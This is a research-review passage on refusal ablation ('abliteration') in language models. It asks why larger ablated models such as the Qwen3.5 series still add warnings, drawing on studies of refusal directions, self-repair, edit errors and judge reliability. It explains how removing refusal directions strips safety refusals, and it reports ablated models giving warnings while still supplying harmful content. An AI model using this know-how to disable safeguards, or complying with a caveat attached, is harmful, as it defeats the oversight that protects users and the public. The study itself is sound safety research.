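### Why knowledge of harm could outlive refusal

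Knowledge of harm can survive ablation only if the model stores it somewhere other than the refusal direction. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that three chat models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, store it this way. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last of the formatting markers that follow it.

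Activations at the end of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to accept a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. At the last marker, they clustered instead by whether the model was going to refuse. Removing the markers also reduced refusals of harmful requests, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and by less in the other two models.

Next, Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the last marker. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests, so they couldn't distinguish the two just by checking whether the model refused. Instead, they designed a test in which the two should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Refusal would push the model towards "No", but a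 belief that the request was harmful would push it towards "Certainly".

For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". The harmfulness direction changed the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction mainly changed its tendency to agree. Reblitz-Richardson partly reproduced the effect of the harmfulness direction, which reversed 33% of judgements in Qwen2.5 14B. An initial effect in Llama 3.1 8B disappeared in a stricter comparison with random directions.

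Arditi and colleagues measured their direction at the formatting markers, so ablating it should mainly remove what Zhao and colleagues call refusal. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so deleting one would leave √(1 − 0.1²), or 99.5%, of the other's length. With so little overlap, an ablated model could still recognise a harmful request almost as well as before.

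Another observation by Arditi and colleagues suggests that the edit removes the connection between recognizing harm and refusing, rather than either ability. They asked an ablated Llama-3 8B to repeat a standard refusal sentence word for word, and it did. The model could still write a refusal but no longer produced one in response to harmful requests.

Geometry alone can't show that recognition survives ablation, because later layers might depend on the deleted direction in ways that cosine similarity doesn't capture. Zhao and colleagues tested whether recognition survives fine-tuning, which is a different intervention from ablation. They fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the researchers' measure of harmfulness at the end of the request hardly changed. The refusal representation was similarly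 stable, though, so fine-tuning may have changed how the models respond to both signals while deleting neither.

Reblitz-Richardson tested directional ablation, with mixed results. In OLMo-3, deleting the refusal direction reduced refusals from 25% to zero and barely changed the accuracy of moral judgement (0.75 before, 0.73 after). In Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of edit lowered that accuracy from 75% to 60.4%, while deleting random directions left it at about 74.7%. The edit evidently damaged something Llama uses for moral judgement.

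The paper attributes the difference to what refusal depends on in each model. Using pairs of matched requests, Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request to the other, either in full or only within a small space of moral directions. In OLMo-3, the restricted copy reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. OLMo-3 appears to refuse based on a narrow signal of harm that lies mostly outside its moral representations. In Llama, the shares were 79% and 85%, so refusal and moral judgement rely on much the same representations. The OLMo-3 result comes from 42 pairs, and a 95% interval for the difference between the two shares includes zero. Qwen2.5 7B, the closest relative of Failure-First's models in the comparison, fell in between, but its 19 pairs were too few to classify it.

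Another difficulty is that the refusal direction may represent harm in general. Anthropic's researchers suspect this, and Arditi and colleagues accept that it is possible. Ablation would then remove more of the model's knowledge of harm than Zhao and colleagues' results imply. Even so, the specific features for weapons or hacking could survive, like the third coordinate in the toy example. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions differ between risk categories, while refusal directions are very similar. Deleting a single direction is therefore unlikely to remove the model's knowledge of every category equally.

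A representation can survive and still have no effect on the reply. *SafeDepth* (2026) examines models that vary how much computation each token receives. A classifier could detect harmful intent from the activations at layer 16, ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one 94.6% of the time. But changing which computations the model carried out afterwards could still reverse the outcome. Showing that an ablated model recognises harm would therefore not prove that this recognition causes its warnings.

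In Anthropic's study, a trick prompt led Claude 3.5 Haiku to start answering a request about explosives. The features for harmful requests became active only once the model had written enough to make the subject plain. At the start of the next sentence, they combined with features that mark a new sentence to produce "However", and the model then declined. A similar mechanism could explain why caution appears partway through an ablated model's reply, after ablation has removed the opening refusal. But the features involved were the general ones that the researchers attribute to later training, so the example doesn't show that pretrained representations can produce a warning by themselves.

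### Whether these representations spread as models grow

The argument depends on larger models having richer or more widely spread representations of harm, for which there is no direct evidence. Merely having such representations can't explain the pattern in Failure-First's results, because smaller models seem to have them too. Qwen 1.5 0.5B is smaller than any model in that series, yet its base version already refuses harmful requests and responds to a refusal direction. If surviving representations produce warnings, the argument must explain why the ablated 0.8B model hedged in only 0.2% of its replies.

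Failure-First's explanation is that larger models spread the representations more widely, but whether this would protect them from ablation depends on how they are spread. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that many components contribute to refusal. The most important attention head accounted for only 11.7% of the measured effect, and it took 67 heads to account for 80%. Deleting a single direction still brought refusals to zero, because directional ablation acts on every component that writes to the residual stream. Spreading a representation across thousands of components therefore doesn't protect it if they all write along the same direction.

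Information about harm survives ablation only if it lies along directions other than the one removed. Larger models plausibly have more of these directions. They have more dimensions and encode more information about particular dangers, so they may represent more kinds of harm separately, each along its own direction. Subtracting one average difference would then leave more of this information intact.

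But a larger model might instead form a more general concept of harm that covers many cases with a single direction. Ablation would then remove more as models grow. A representation can also become more accurate without becoming harder to remove.

The existing experiments can't show which of these possibilities is correct. Zhao and colleagues used only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the models that Kissane and colleagues compared differ in developer and training data as well as size. Yu and colleagues covered a wide range of sizes and describe moral concepts as distributed, but they tested the effect of adding moral directions, which doesn't show how many an editor would have to delete. Reblitz-Richardson notes that comparing different sizes within one model family could separate the effects of size and training, which can't be told apart in the paper's own four models.

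## The view that the edit leaves part of the refusal mechanism in place

Post-training may teach a model to refuse through several partly separate mechanisms, and deleting one direction may disable only some of them. Under this rival explanation, caution in a larger ablated model would come from components that still produce refusal because the edit did not reach them, and pretraining would have no special role.

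Suppose the strengths of a model's routes to refusal add up, and the model refuses when the total is at least 4. A small model has routes of strength 5 and 1, and a large model has routes of strength 5 and 4.5. Before the edit, the totals are 6 and 9.5, so both models refuse and their behavior doesn't reveal the difference in their second routes. Deleting the first route removes 5 from each total. The small model is left with 1 and complies, while the large model is left with 4.5 and still refuses.

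This example predicts refusals, but Failure-First mainly reported warnings. To explain the warnings, the example needs a second, lower threshold, say 2, above which a model hedges without refusing. A large model with routes of 5 and 3 would then hedge after the edit. This is roughly Wedd's account, and it assumes that warnings and refusals come from the same signal at different strengths.

The 9B counts fit that assumption poorly. Some requests are far more dangerous than others, so the surviving signal should vary. If it is often strong enough to cause a warning, it should sometimes be strong enough to cause a refusal. But if the counts are right, the ablated 9B model hedged 924 times and never refused.

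### Several refusal directions

A route to refusal could most simply survive the edit by using a different direction from the one removed. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for such directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They started from a random direction, rather than averaging activations, and adjusted it until it met much the same requirements as the direction Arditi and colleagues chose, controlling refusal both when added and when deleted.

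They then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call cones. A cone contains every combination of N perpendicular directions with weights that are not negative:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model. They tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and deleting them one at a time. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the cone gained dimensions, but more slowly in larger models. The researchers suggest that larger models have more room for these cones because they use more numbers per position (5,120 in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model).

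A direction belongs in a refusal cone only if deleting it alone stops the model from refusing. The larger cones in larger models therefore give an editor more ways to switch refusal off with a single deletion, but they don't show that the model has the backups the leftover-circuitry view needs. In the large model of the example, neither route would belong in a cone, because deleting either one leaves the other strong enough to cause a refusal.

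Deleting any one of several perpendicular directions could be enough because they can depend on one another. Suppose an activation has a component of 3 along r and 1 along a perpendicular direction v, and a later layer adds the r component to the v component, raising it to 4. Deleting r before that layer leaves the v component at 1, and it stays there because the layer has nothing to add. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of dependence when they deleted one of two perpendicular refusal directions and the other became weaker in later layers.

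They therefore searched for directions that meet a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are independent if deleting one doesn't change how strongly the activations express the other at any layer. They found several, though each new one tended to control refusal less well than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting more of them together produced steadily more harmful answers, and deleting four or more had a larger effect than deleting the usual difference-of-means direction.

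This is the best evidence for separate routes, because the effects of the deletions add up, but it comes from a 2B model. If a model that small already has several independent routes, their existence alone can't explain why caution appears only in larger ones. The secondary routes would also have to become stronger with size, which the experiment did not test.

Other directions seem to feed into the main one. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025), Pan, Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse a range of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safety training) and examined how this changed its activations. A dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller directions responded to features of particular jailbreaks, such as role-play or an imaginary setting.

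Deleting one of the smaller directions stopped the model from refusing one type of jailbreak but did not change its response to the others. Deleting the dominant direction ended its ability to refuse altogether. Pan and colleagues expect larger models and more varied training data to produce more directions, though they did not test this. Even if they are right, extra directions that act through the dominant one can't sustain refusal once that direction is deleted.

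### Whether different refusals share a final step

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, and these refusals have their own directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories included harmful requests, such as those for hate speech or help with crime, as well as requests that were incomplete, required abilities the model lacks, or treated the model as human. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

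Despite these differences, adding any of the directions had much the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests increased together, and at the reported strengths most directions pushed both rates above 90%. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals. For example, the direction for requests that treat the model as human led it to stress that it isn't human. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly reports that adding a direction for either missing knowledge or safety generally increased refusals, and that the choice between them changed the reason the model gave.

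Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions work like a single control knob. This result suggests that the directions share a final step, but adding a direction is a weak test for backup routes. In the earlier example, adding 4 to either route would make any model refuse, so the two routes would look interchangeable. Only deleting one route can show whether the other produces refusal without it.

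In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested both adding and deleting directions. They count a behaviour as one-dimensional if a single direction can reliably produce and suppress it, and further directions add little. They compared sets of one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and one was enough for refusals of harmful requests in both models. Different ways of calculating the direction gave distinct results that worked about equally well. This is direct evidence against a strong second route to refusal in models of these sizes.

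Deleting the safety directions had little effect when the model refused because an instruction told it to refuse every request. Even five directions calculated from these general refusals did not reliably control them. Deleting the five left Llama refusing and made many of Qwen's replies incoherent.

The usual edit can therefore leave in place a mechanism by which written instructions cause refusal. This may partly explain why the ablated Llama-2 7B in the 2024 experiments still refused so often with its default system prompt. But it isn't the whole explanation, because a narrower instruction to decline harmful requests did not preserve refusal in either of the newer models.

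Refusals in different languages seem to share a mechanism. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages. Deleting a direction calculated from the English prompts made models comply more often in all 13. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, deleting directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts raised compliance to around 90% or more in every language where the model had refused reliably. However, the prompts were translations of one another, so the experiment varied the language but not the kind of harm.

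These studies cover models about as large as the 9B model that showed the most hedging in the Failure-First series. At that size, one well-chosen direction usually controls most safety refusals. The studies counted refusals but not warnings, so they could have missed a weaker signal that produces only caveats.

### How concentrated the mechanism is

Refusal could have separate routes through the network even if it depended on a small part of it, though they would be less likely. According to the literature review in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), Wei and colleagues in 2024 traced safety to about 3% of a model's parameters, largely separate from those needed for general usefulness. In a 9B model, 3% is 270 million parameters, which leaves plenty of room for more than one route.

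In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) examined whole components instead of individual weights. They took one refusal direction from each of four models and looked for the attention and MLP components that contribute to it. They first deleted the direction from the outputs of all the components before a chosen layer, then found a smaller set where deleting it had nearly the same effect. The table gives the size of each smaller set, the effect of editing it as a share of the effect of deleting the direction from the residual stream at the chosen layer, and the attack success rate after editing only the excluded components.

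| Model | Components in the set | Share of full effect | Success rate from the excluded components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |

The excluded components contribute to refusal in Qwen and Mistral but hardly matter in Gemma and Phi. Siu and colleagues interpret the contribution as redundancy, but leave open whether it comes from the models' architecture, training or size. The four models don't show a simple trend with size, since the 4B model has a higher rate than the 24B one.

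Editing only the selected components in Qwen and Mistral achieved 91% and 100% of the full effect, even though the excluded components could still write along the refusal direction. The excluded components evidently couldn't sustain most refusals on their own, so this redundancy wouldn't defeat an edit. But the experiment covered only one direction in each model, so it can't rule out that another direction also supports refusal.

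### Self-repair by later layers

Some routes to refusal might become active only after the edit. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled attention layers in a language model while it recalled facts, and found that another layer compensated, which is called self-repair. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might teach the remaining parts to fill in. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) disabled individual attention heads and found self-repair in several model families and sizes, though it was incomplete and varied widely.

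Self-repair can happen without a dedicated backup. McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the most likely next token, and these layers can make up for a loss by lowering the score less. Suppose two routes add 5 and 4 to a model's refusal signal, and a later layer subtracts 2 whenever the signal is strong, for a total of 7. If the first route is deleted and the remaining signal is too weak to trigger the subtraction, the total is 4 and the model still refuses. With the subtraction, the total would be 2, which is too low for a refusal.

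In Qwen3 4B, Siu and colleagues found two MLP components whose outputs oppose the refusal direction. They did not test whether this opposition weakens after an edit.

The studies of self-repair disabled whole components, so later components could write the same information again. Full directional ablation removes the refusal direction from every layer's output, so a later layer can't restore it. That layer could compensate only by writing along another direction that also leads to refusal.

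Joad and colleagues cite a roughly similar finding by Prakash and colleagues, who identified refusal features that stay dormant until earlier features are suppressed. Developers can also train a model to rebuild refusal after its direction is deleted. It is unclear whether the ablated Qwen3.5 models repair themselves. Finding out would require comparing their later layers before and after the edit.

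### Errors in the edit itself

Part of the refusal mechanism can also survive because the editor removed the wrong direction, in which case the edit may not reduce refusals at all. In one of Young's tests, a version of Gemma 4 31B edited with a difference-of-means direction refused more often than the original model.

Joad and colleagues show how much the prompts used to calculate a direction matter. They deleted each of their 11 directions and counted how many previously refused harmful requests the model stopped refusing. They then did the same with a direction calculated from a mixture of prompts from all the categories.

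| Model | Refusals reversed by single-category directions | Refusals reversed by the mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% to 14.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% to 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.9% to 73.5% | 87.1% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with a statement elsewhere in the paper that deleting the general safety direction largely ended safety refusals. In the table they come from, that direction reversed only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma. Still, the gap between single and mixed directions is large in all three models, and anyone who tested only a single-category direction could easily conclude that the edit had left refusal in place.

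Geometry accounts for part of the gap. If k directions have the same length and every pair has a cosine similarity of c, the squared similarity between their average and any one of them is

cos² = [1 + (k − 1)c] / k

For 11 directions with pairwise similarities of 0.5, this is 6/11, or about 0.55. Deleting the average therefore leaves about 45% of the signal along each direction. Deleting one of the directions removes all of the signal along it but leaves 75% of the signal along each of the others.

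Estimates can also be poor because they rely on too few prompts, and this could produce a trend with model size even if the refusal mechanism stayed the same. Suppose an editor uses n harmful and n harmless prompts, and each of the D coordinates varies independently between prompts with variance σ². The calculated difference is then the true difference d plus a random error, which has an expected squared length of 2σ²D/n. In a space with many dimensions the error is nearly perpendicular to d, so the squared similarity between the estimated and true directions is about

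cos² ≈ |d|² / (|d|² + 2σ²D/n)

If n = 32, σ² = 1 and |d|² = 256, then with 1,024 coordinates the squared error is 64 and cos² is 0.8, so deleting the estimated direction leaves 20% of the true signal. With 4,096 coordinates, the error is 256 and cos² is 0.5, so half of the signal remains. Real activations don't vary independently in every coordinate, and the true difference may grow with width, which would offset the error. But using the same number of prompts for every model could in principle make edits less complete in larger ones.

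Even a perfect estimate may not be enough, because setting a component to zero doesn't necessarily make it neutral. In the earlier toy example, the average harmful activation had a component of 2 along r, and the average harmless one had −3. Ablation sets both to 0, which is closer to the harmful average. If later layers produce a refusal whenever the component is above −1, the ablated model will still refuse.

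The architecture can also interfere with the edit. Some transformers normalise the output of each attention or MLP component before adding it to the residual stream. Normalisation divides the vector by a measure of its size, which preserves its direction, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, which can change that direction.

In the same toy example, the edited layer's output was (−0.32, 0.24, 0.5), which had no component along r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the learned factors are 1, 2 and 1, the output becomes (−0.32, 0.48, 0.5), ignoring the division. Its component along r is then −0.192 + 0.384 = 0.192. An edit to the output matrix comes before this scaling, so it can't prevent that component from returning. Young confirms that part of an ablated direction reaches the residual stream in models with this design.

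Architecture more plausibly explains differences between model families than a trend within one. If all four Qwen3.5 models place their normalisation in the same way, normalisation could explain the trend only through learned factors that change with model size.

### Failure-First's four refusal directions

Wedd's account relies on four refusal directions from Failure-First, which divided its 20 harmful prompts into four categories (nine on cyberattacks, four on fraud, four on intrusion and three on weapons) and calculated a direction for each category in the small Qwen2.5 model. The average cosine similarity between the directions was 0.132, and the project put their dimensionality at 3.96.

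Four directions can't span more than four dimensions, so 3.96 means only that these four are nearly perpendicular. One common measure of effective dimension, based on the entropy of the singular values, gives about 3.96 for the six pairwise similarities that Failure-First lists and slightly more, 4.00, for four random directions in a space of 896 dimensions. With eight categories, the same method could have produced a figure close to eight.

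The directions may also represent topics instead of refusal, since three prompts about weapons share vocabulary as well as being harmful. Larger studies have this problem too. Young cites work by Petrov in which comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topics produced no working refusal direction.

The problem is worse in a model that rarely refuses. In a separate test, the unedited Qwen model refused only one of 20 harmful prompts, so there was little refusal for the directions to represent. Failure-First attributes the low rate to the model's small size, but size can't fully explain it, because Du and colleagues found that Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a similarly small model, refused 85% of harmful prompts.

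The same test also casts doubt on the project's overall refusal direction, which it calculated from 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts. Adding the direction should have produced more refusals, but at the lowest strength the only refusal disappeared. At higher strengths, adding or subtracting the direction turned nearly all the replies into gibberish. Failure-First suggests that the direction encodes general structure that the model needs to write coherent text.

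The dimensionality falls through the network, from 3.96 in the earliest layers to 3.82 in the last. Failure-First interprets this as separate checks for each category merging into a more unified decision. A drop of 0.14 is weak support for that interpretation. Merging would also count against the project's conclusion, because deleting the merged direction would block all four routes.

Even if the four directions were real, deleting the usual refusal direction would weaken all four rather than remove only one, because it is an average over all the harmful prompts and so overlaps with each category. For four directions of equal length with pairwise similarities of 0.132, the squared cosine between each direction and their average is 0.35, so the edit would leave about 65% of the signal in every category. For Wedd's account to hold, that 65% would have to have almost no effect in the ablated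 0.8B model yet produce warnings in nearly half of the replies at 9B. Failure-First did not delete any of the four category directions separately, so it has not shown that any of them controls refusal.

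## The view that larger models only sound more cautious

On the stylistic explanation, a larger ablated model adds warnings because it imitates careful writing more closely, which is also why it writes better paragraphs. The warnings need not mean that anything is restraining the model. A grader who counts them would record more caution, even though the user gets just as much help.

Pretraining could produce this difference between small and large models. Learning common patterns such as grammar greatly improves a model's predictions, so even small models learn them. Caveats are rarer and depend on the subject, the audience and the kind of document, so a model may need to be larger to use them in the right places. Directional ablation could easily leave these caveats intact, because the people editing a model usually choose which direction to remove for its effect on how a reply opens.

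Longer replies could produce the same trend even if larger models were no better at imitating caution. Suppose each paragraph has a 5% chance of containing a caveat, independently of the others. A reply of n paragraphs then has a 1 − 0.95ⁿ chance of containing at least one, which is 14% for three paragraphs and 46% for twelve. If larger models just wrote more, graders would mark more of their replies as hedged.

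### Caution in wording and caution in substance

Failure-First's main explanation also traces the warnings to pretraining, but the two accounts differ on what survives the edit. Suppose a nurse and a would-be poisoner ask an ablated model about the same drug, and the poisoner states the purpose. If the model still represents harm and this still affects its behaviour, the poisoner should get less detail, at least sometimes. If only a style has survived, both should get the same information with much the same disclaimer, because the subject prompts it.

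Even a model that only sounds cautious has to represent something about which subjects are dangerous, or it couldn't put warnings in the right places. Finding such a representation in an ablated model therefore wouldn't refute the stylistic explanation. Refuting it would require showing that the representation sometimes leads the model to withhold help.

Failure-First argues that larger models only sound more cautious after refusal is ablated. It reports a broad success rate at or near 100% at every model size, and concludes that only the manner of complying changes. It calls safety-sounding language "a feature of high-quality text" that larger models reproduce even after ablation. The project also renamed the effect "hedging re-emergence", which fits this reading.

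Failure-First found the same split in robot-control tests, where it graded half of the replies as hedged and none as outright refusals. In the hedged replies, the models voiced a safety concern and then produced the dangerous sequence of actions. Words and conduct are easier to tell apart here than in a chat, because a disclaimer doesn't stop a robot arm. These results show that a model can give a warning without acting on it, but they don't compare models by size.

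The argument also depends on the meaning of the hedged grade, PARTIAL, which the project defines in two ways. Its description of its assessment services defines a PARTIAL reply as one that contains the requested content along with disclaimers. Failure-First's *7 Framework Integrations* defines the grade as "Safety hedging with partial harmful content". Under the second definition, a hedged reply may omit some of the requested content, so a broad rate of 100% would not show that users got everything they asked for.

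The stylistic explanation doesn't easily account for the smallest Qwen3.5 model, whose hedging almost disappeared after ablation in Failure-First's counts. If the hedging were only a habit of style, it should have survived ablation, and the 0.8B model wasn't too small to have learned the habit, since it wrote caveats before ablation. The 9B counts fit the explanation better, though the doubts about the project's labelling apply to both sizes.

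### Hedged compliance in other tests

Adam Hadley reports on hedged compliance in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point. His organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. The models refused 57% of the time. Hedged compliance was the second-largest category, at 15% of all replies and about a third of those that weren't refusals.

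These rates mostly describe unedited models. Only two of the 27 were ablated, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Hadley doesn't report how often those two hedged or compare hedging by model size. The study therefore shows that hedged compliance is common in unedited models, but not whether it increases with size after ablation.

Its definition also differs from Failure-First's. Hadley defines hedged compliance as a reply that opens with a refusal and then supplies the full content, though he later describes it as a warning followed by the content. Failure-First might not label a reply that opens with a refusal PARTIAL, because it has a separate label for harmful answers that look like refusals. Ablation should affect opening refusals more than later caveats.

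Hadley writes that in these exchanges the model identified the request as harmful, said so and carried on regardless. Under the stylistic explanation, the warning isn't enough to show that the model identified harm, because the subject alone could prompt the same wording without the model representing anything about the user's purpose. Hadley did find that stated purpose affected compliance in the models he tested, which rose from 17% to 42% when an identical request was presented as research. But this result doesn't show what prompts the warnings.

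Other comparisons suggest that hedging depends heavily on who made the model. *DeflectBench* (2026), which asks models to write fallacious arguments, calls compliance with substantial disclaimers a "soft refusal". Claude gave soft refusals about a quarter of the time, while the three other models nearly always refused outright or complied without substantial disclaimers. One way of framing the task raised Claude's share to 75.5%. Claude's replies also had far more room for disclaimers, averaging 493 tokens compared with 65 for Grok.

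Failure-First found a similar difference between developers in its own data. It graded 40.9% of replies from the Qwen family as hedged, compared with 6.2% of replies from all other models except the larger ablated ones. If larger models hedged only because they imitate careful prose better, large models from other developers should hedge often too. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because a model that refuses gives no answer to hedge. The project also reports a 76.2% hedging rate for larger ablated models. That is well above the 45.8% in its counts for the 9B model, so it must come from a different selection of models or replies.

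### How much the result depends on the judge

Hedged replies are also the hardest to grade. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) compared several automated judges with human labels in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*. Two people labelled the replies of ten models and their ablated versions to the same ten prompts, and agreed on 195 of the 200 replies. ChatGPT-5's refusal counts correlated with the human counts at about 0.98, compared with 0.79 for the smaller model GLM-4 and 0.75 for a keyword search. The counts from one open model, GPT-oss, correlated negatively with the human counts.

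The keyword search counted too many refusals because it flagged stock disclaimers in otherwise harmless answers, which can make a hedging model look safer than it is. Smaller judge models often missed refusals that were indirect or mixed with partial help, so they can make an evasive model look more compliant. Several judges also undercounted refusals once the responding model had been ablated, so a judge's bias may change with the ablation it is supposed to evaluate.

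Even the 0.98 should be treated with some caution, because it compares total counts for each model, which can match when individual labels don't, and half of the ten prompts were harmless. Agnihotri and colleagues also told their judges to count any attempt to fulfil a request, even a partial one, as a non-refusal, so a judge can follow the instruction perfectly without measuring hedging at all.

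Young made a much larger comparison, with 42 ablated models and 972 harmful prompts, but had no human labels. One measure searched each reply for 33 stock phrases. The other was WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise refusals and harmful replies. Young expected the keyword search to find fewer refusals, but in the first 100 tokens of the replies it found 0.5 percentage points more on average. This average is small because large differences in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Regardless of direction, the two measures differed by an average of 7 points per model.

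When the search covered whole replies, up to a limit of 512 tokens, its refusal rate was 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's. The gap was 17.7 points in replies that reached the limit and nearly zero in shorter ones. Young attributes this to disclaimers that appear late in long answers that WildGuard counts as compliance. This is independent evidence that ablated models in several families still add caveats while complying.

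Young's counts also allow a rough test of whether the edit changes this habit. The edit turned many refusals into answers, but among replies that WildGuard didn't label as refusals, the share containing a stock phrase was about 28% for the original models and 27% for the ablated ones. This would be expected if caveats were part of the style of an answer and not the decision to give one. The test is rough because the original models answered mainly the milder prompts, and a stock phrase isn't always a caveat.

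The same calculation gives about 23% for the ablated Qwen models with 4 and 7 billion parameters and 28% for the ablated models with 22 to 32 billion. This increase is small for such a large difference in size, and the group of larger models includes families other than Qwen. Hedging rose far more in the Qwen3.5 series, from almost none to nearly half of all replies.

Agreement between the keyword search and WildGuard also fell after ablation. Young measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.73 for the original models and 0.39 for the ablated ones. Two language-model judges agreed much more closely, at 0.82, but they could make the same mistakes.

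Failure-First's *The Benchmark You Cited Might Be Wrong* describes the same problem with the project's own graders. Six of seven language models correctly graded all 20 replies in a set of obvious refusals and obvious compliance. The seventh, Nemotron 3 Nano, got four wrong. It graded a script for sending threatening messages as partial compliance because of "extensive caveats and warnings" that the reply didn't contain. On ambiguous replies from the project's wider data, agreement between graders fell to a kappa of 0.32.

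It is also unclear which grader scored the Qwen3.5 series, because a Failure-First disclosure standard lists DeepSeek-R1 1.5B as the project's grader instead of Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Warnings that come with less help

People who think some safety survives can reasonably reply that a model may give a vaguer answer as well as a warning. If a user asks how to get into a locked car, the model might mention theft and then describe each step, or it might mention theft and say only that locksmiths have special tools. Both replies comply in some sense, but the second withholds most of what the user wanted.

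Several grading schemes recognise this kind of reply. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) defines partial compliance as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) told its human raters to count an answer as a refusal if it looked helpful but withheld the core information. The judges used by Agnihotri and colleagues would probably have labelled many such answers as non-refusals. The same evasive reply can count as evidence for or against safety surviving, depending on the grading instructions.

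Qwen models may be especially prone to withholding information without saying so. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) analysed how 16 models decline requests and found that 22–34% of the Qwen models' non-compliant replies were implicit, compared with 10% or less for most other models. If the Qwen3.5 models share this tendency and it survives ablation, some of their hedged replies may contain less of the requested information than the broad success rate suggests.

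Testing this view requires separate scores for tone and usefulness. *Jagged Judges* (2026) rates hedging and refusal on separate five-point scales, so a reply can be full of caveats and still count as complete compliance. StrongREJECT, a benchmark introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), also measures quality. Its rubric, reproduced in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), records whether the reply refused, then rates how convincing and how specific it was, each from 1 to 5. Specificity is the more useful score here, because a warning might make a reply less convincing without removing any information.

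Substance is harder to score than tone. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) used three language models to judge translations and summaries. Their agreement, measured by multi-rater kappa, was about 0.98 on refusals and 0.75–0.80 on disclaimers. They couldn't score sanitisation consistently and agreed only roughly on quality. Judges can therefore count warnings fairly reliably when asked about them separately, but may miss the softened content that would show real restraint.

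### Weak answers that look like restraint

A model may also give a vague answer because it can't give a better one. The StrongREJECT paper found that attacks which get past safety training tend to make models less capable, so the absence of a refusal is weak evidence that the user got anything useful. The paper studied jailbreak prompts, but editing a model's weights could also make it less capable.

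Made-up specificity scores on the five-point scale show how to tell these cases apart:

| What is happening | Unreserved replies | Hedged replies | Similar harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warnings are only wording | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The model withholds detail when it warns | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| The edit has damaged the model | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If half of each model's replies were unreserved and half were hedged, all three models would have a strict success rate of 50% and a broad rate of 100%. A real comparison would also have to match the requests, because a model may hedge more on the questions that are hardest for it to answer.

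Young's results suggest that ablation usually does only modest general damage. Average scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and coding changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points across the 42 ablated models. Yet in the 22–32B models, a second classifier judged only 75.1% of non-refusals harmful. The remaining quarter could reflect restraint or incompetence. Some replies may also have stopped too early, since about two-thirds of the non-refusals from the 42 models reached the 512-token limit.

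Hadley's figures show a similar gap. In his study, 43% of replies were not refusals, but only about a third of all replies gave meaningful help beyond an ordinary web search. Roughly 10% of replies therefore neither refused nor helped much, or more if some refusals contained useful information. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) states that "a refusal rate is not a safety rating," and Hadley recommends measuring willingness and usefulness separately.

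Researchers can separate lost competence from caution by testing models on harmless subjects, where restraint about dangerous information can't explain errors. Young cites work in which models had been aligned to refuse harmless topics, and jailbreaking them then cut their accuracy by up to 92%.

Accounting for differences in competence could also reverse the apparent trend in the Qwen3.5 series. An ablated 0.8B model that answers every request without a caveat gets a perfect strict success rate even if its instructions are useless. A 9B model that adds warnings to accurate instructions gets a lower rate, though it helps a malicious user more.

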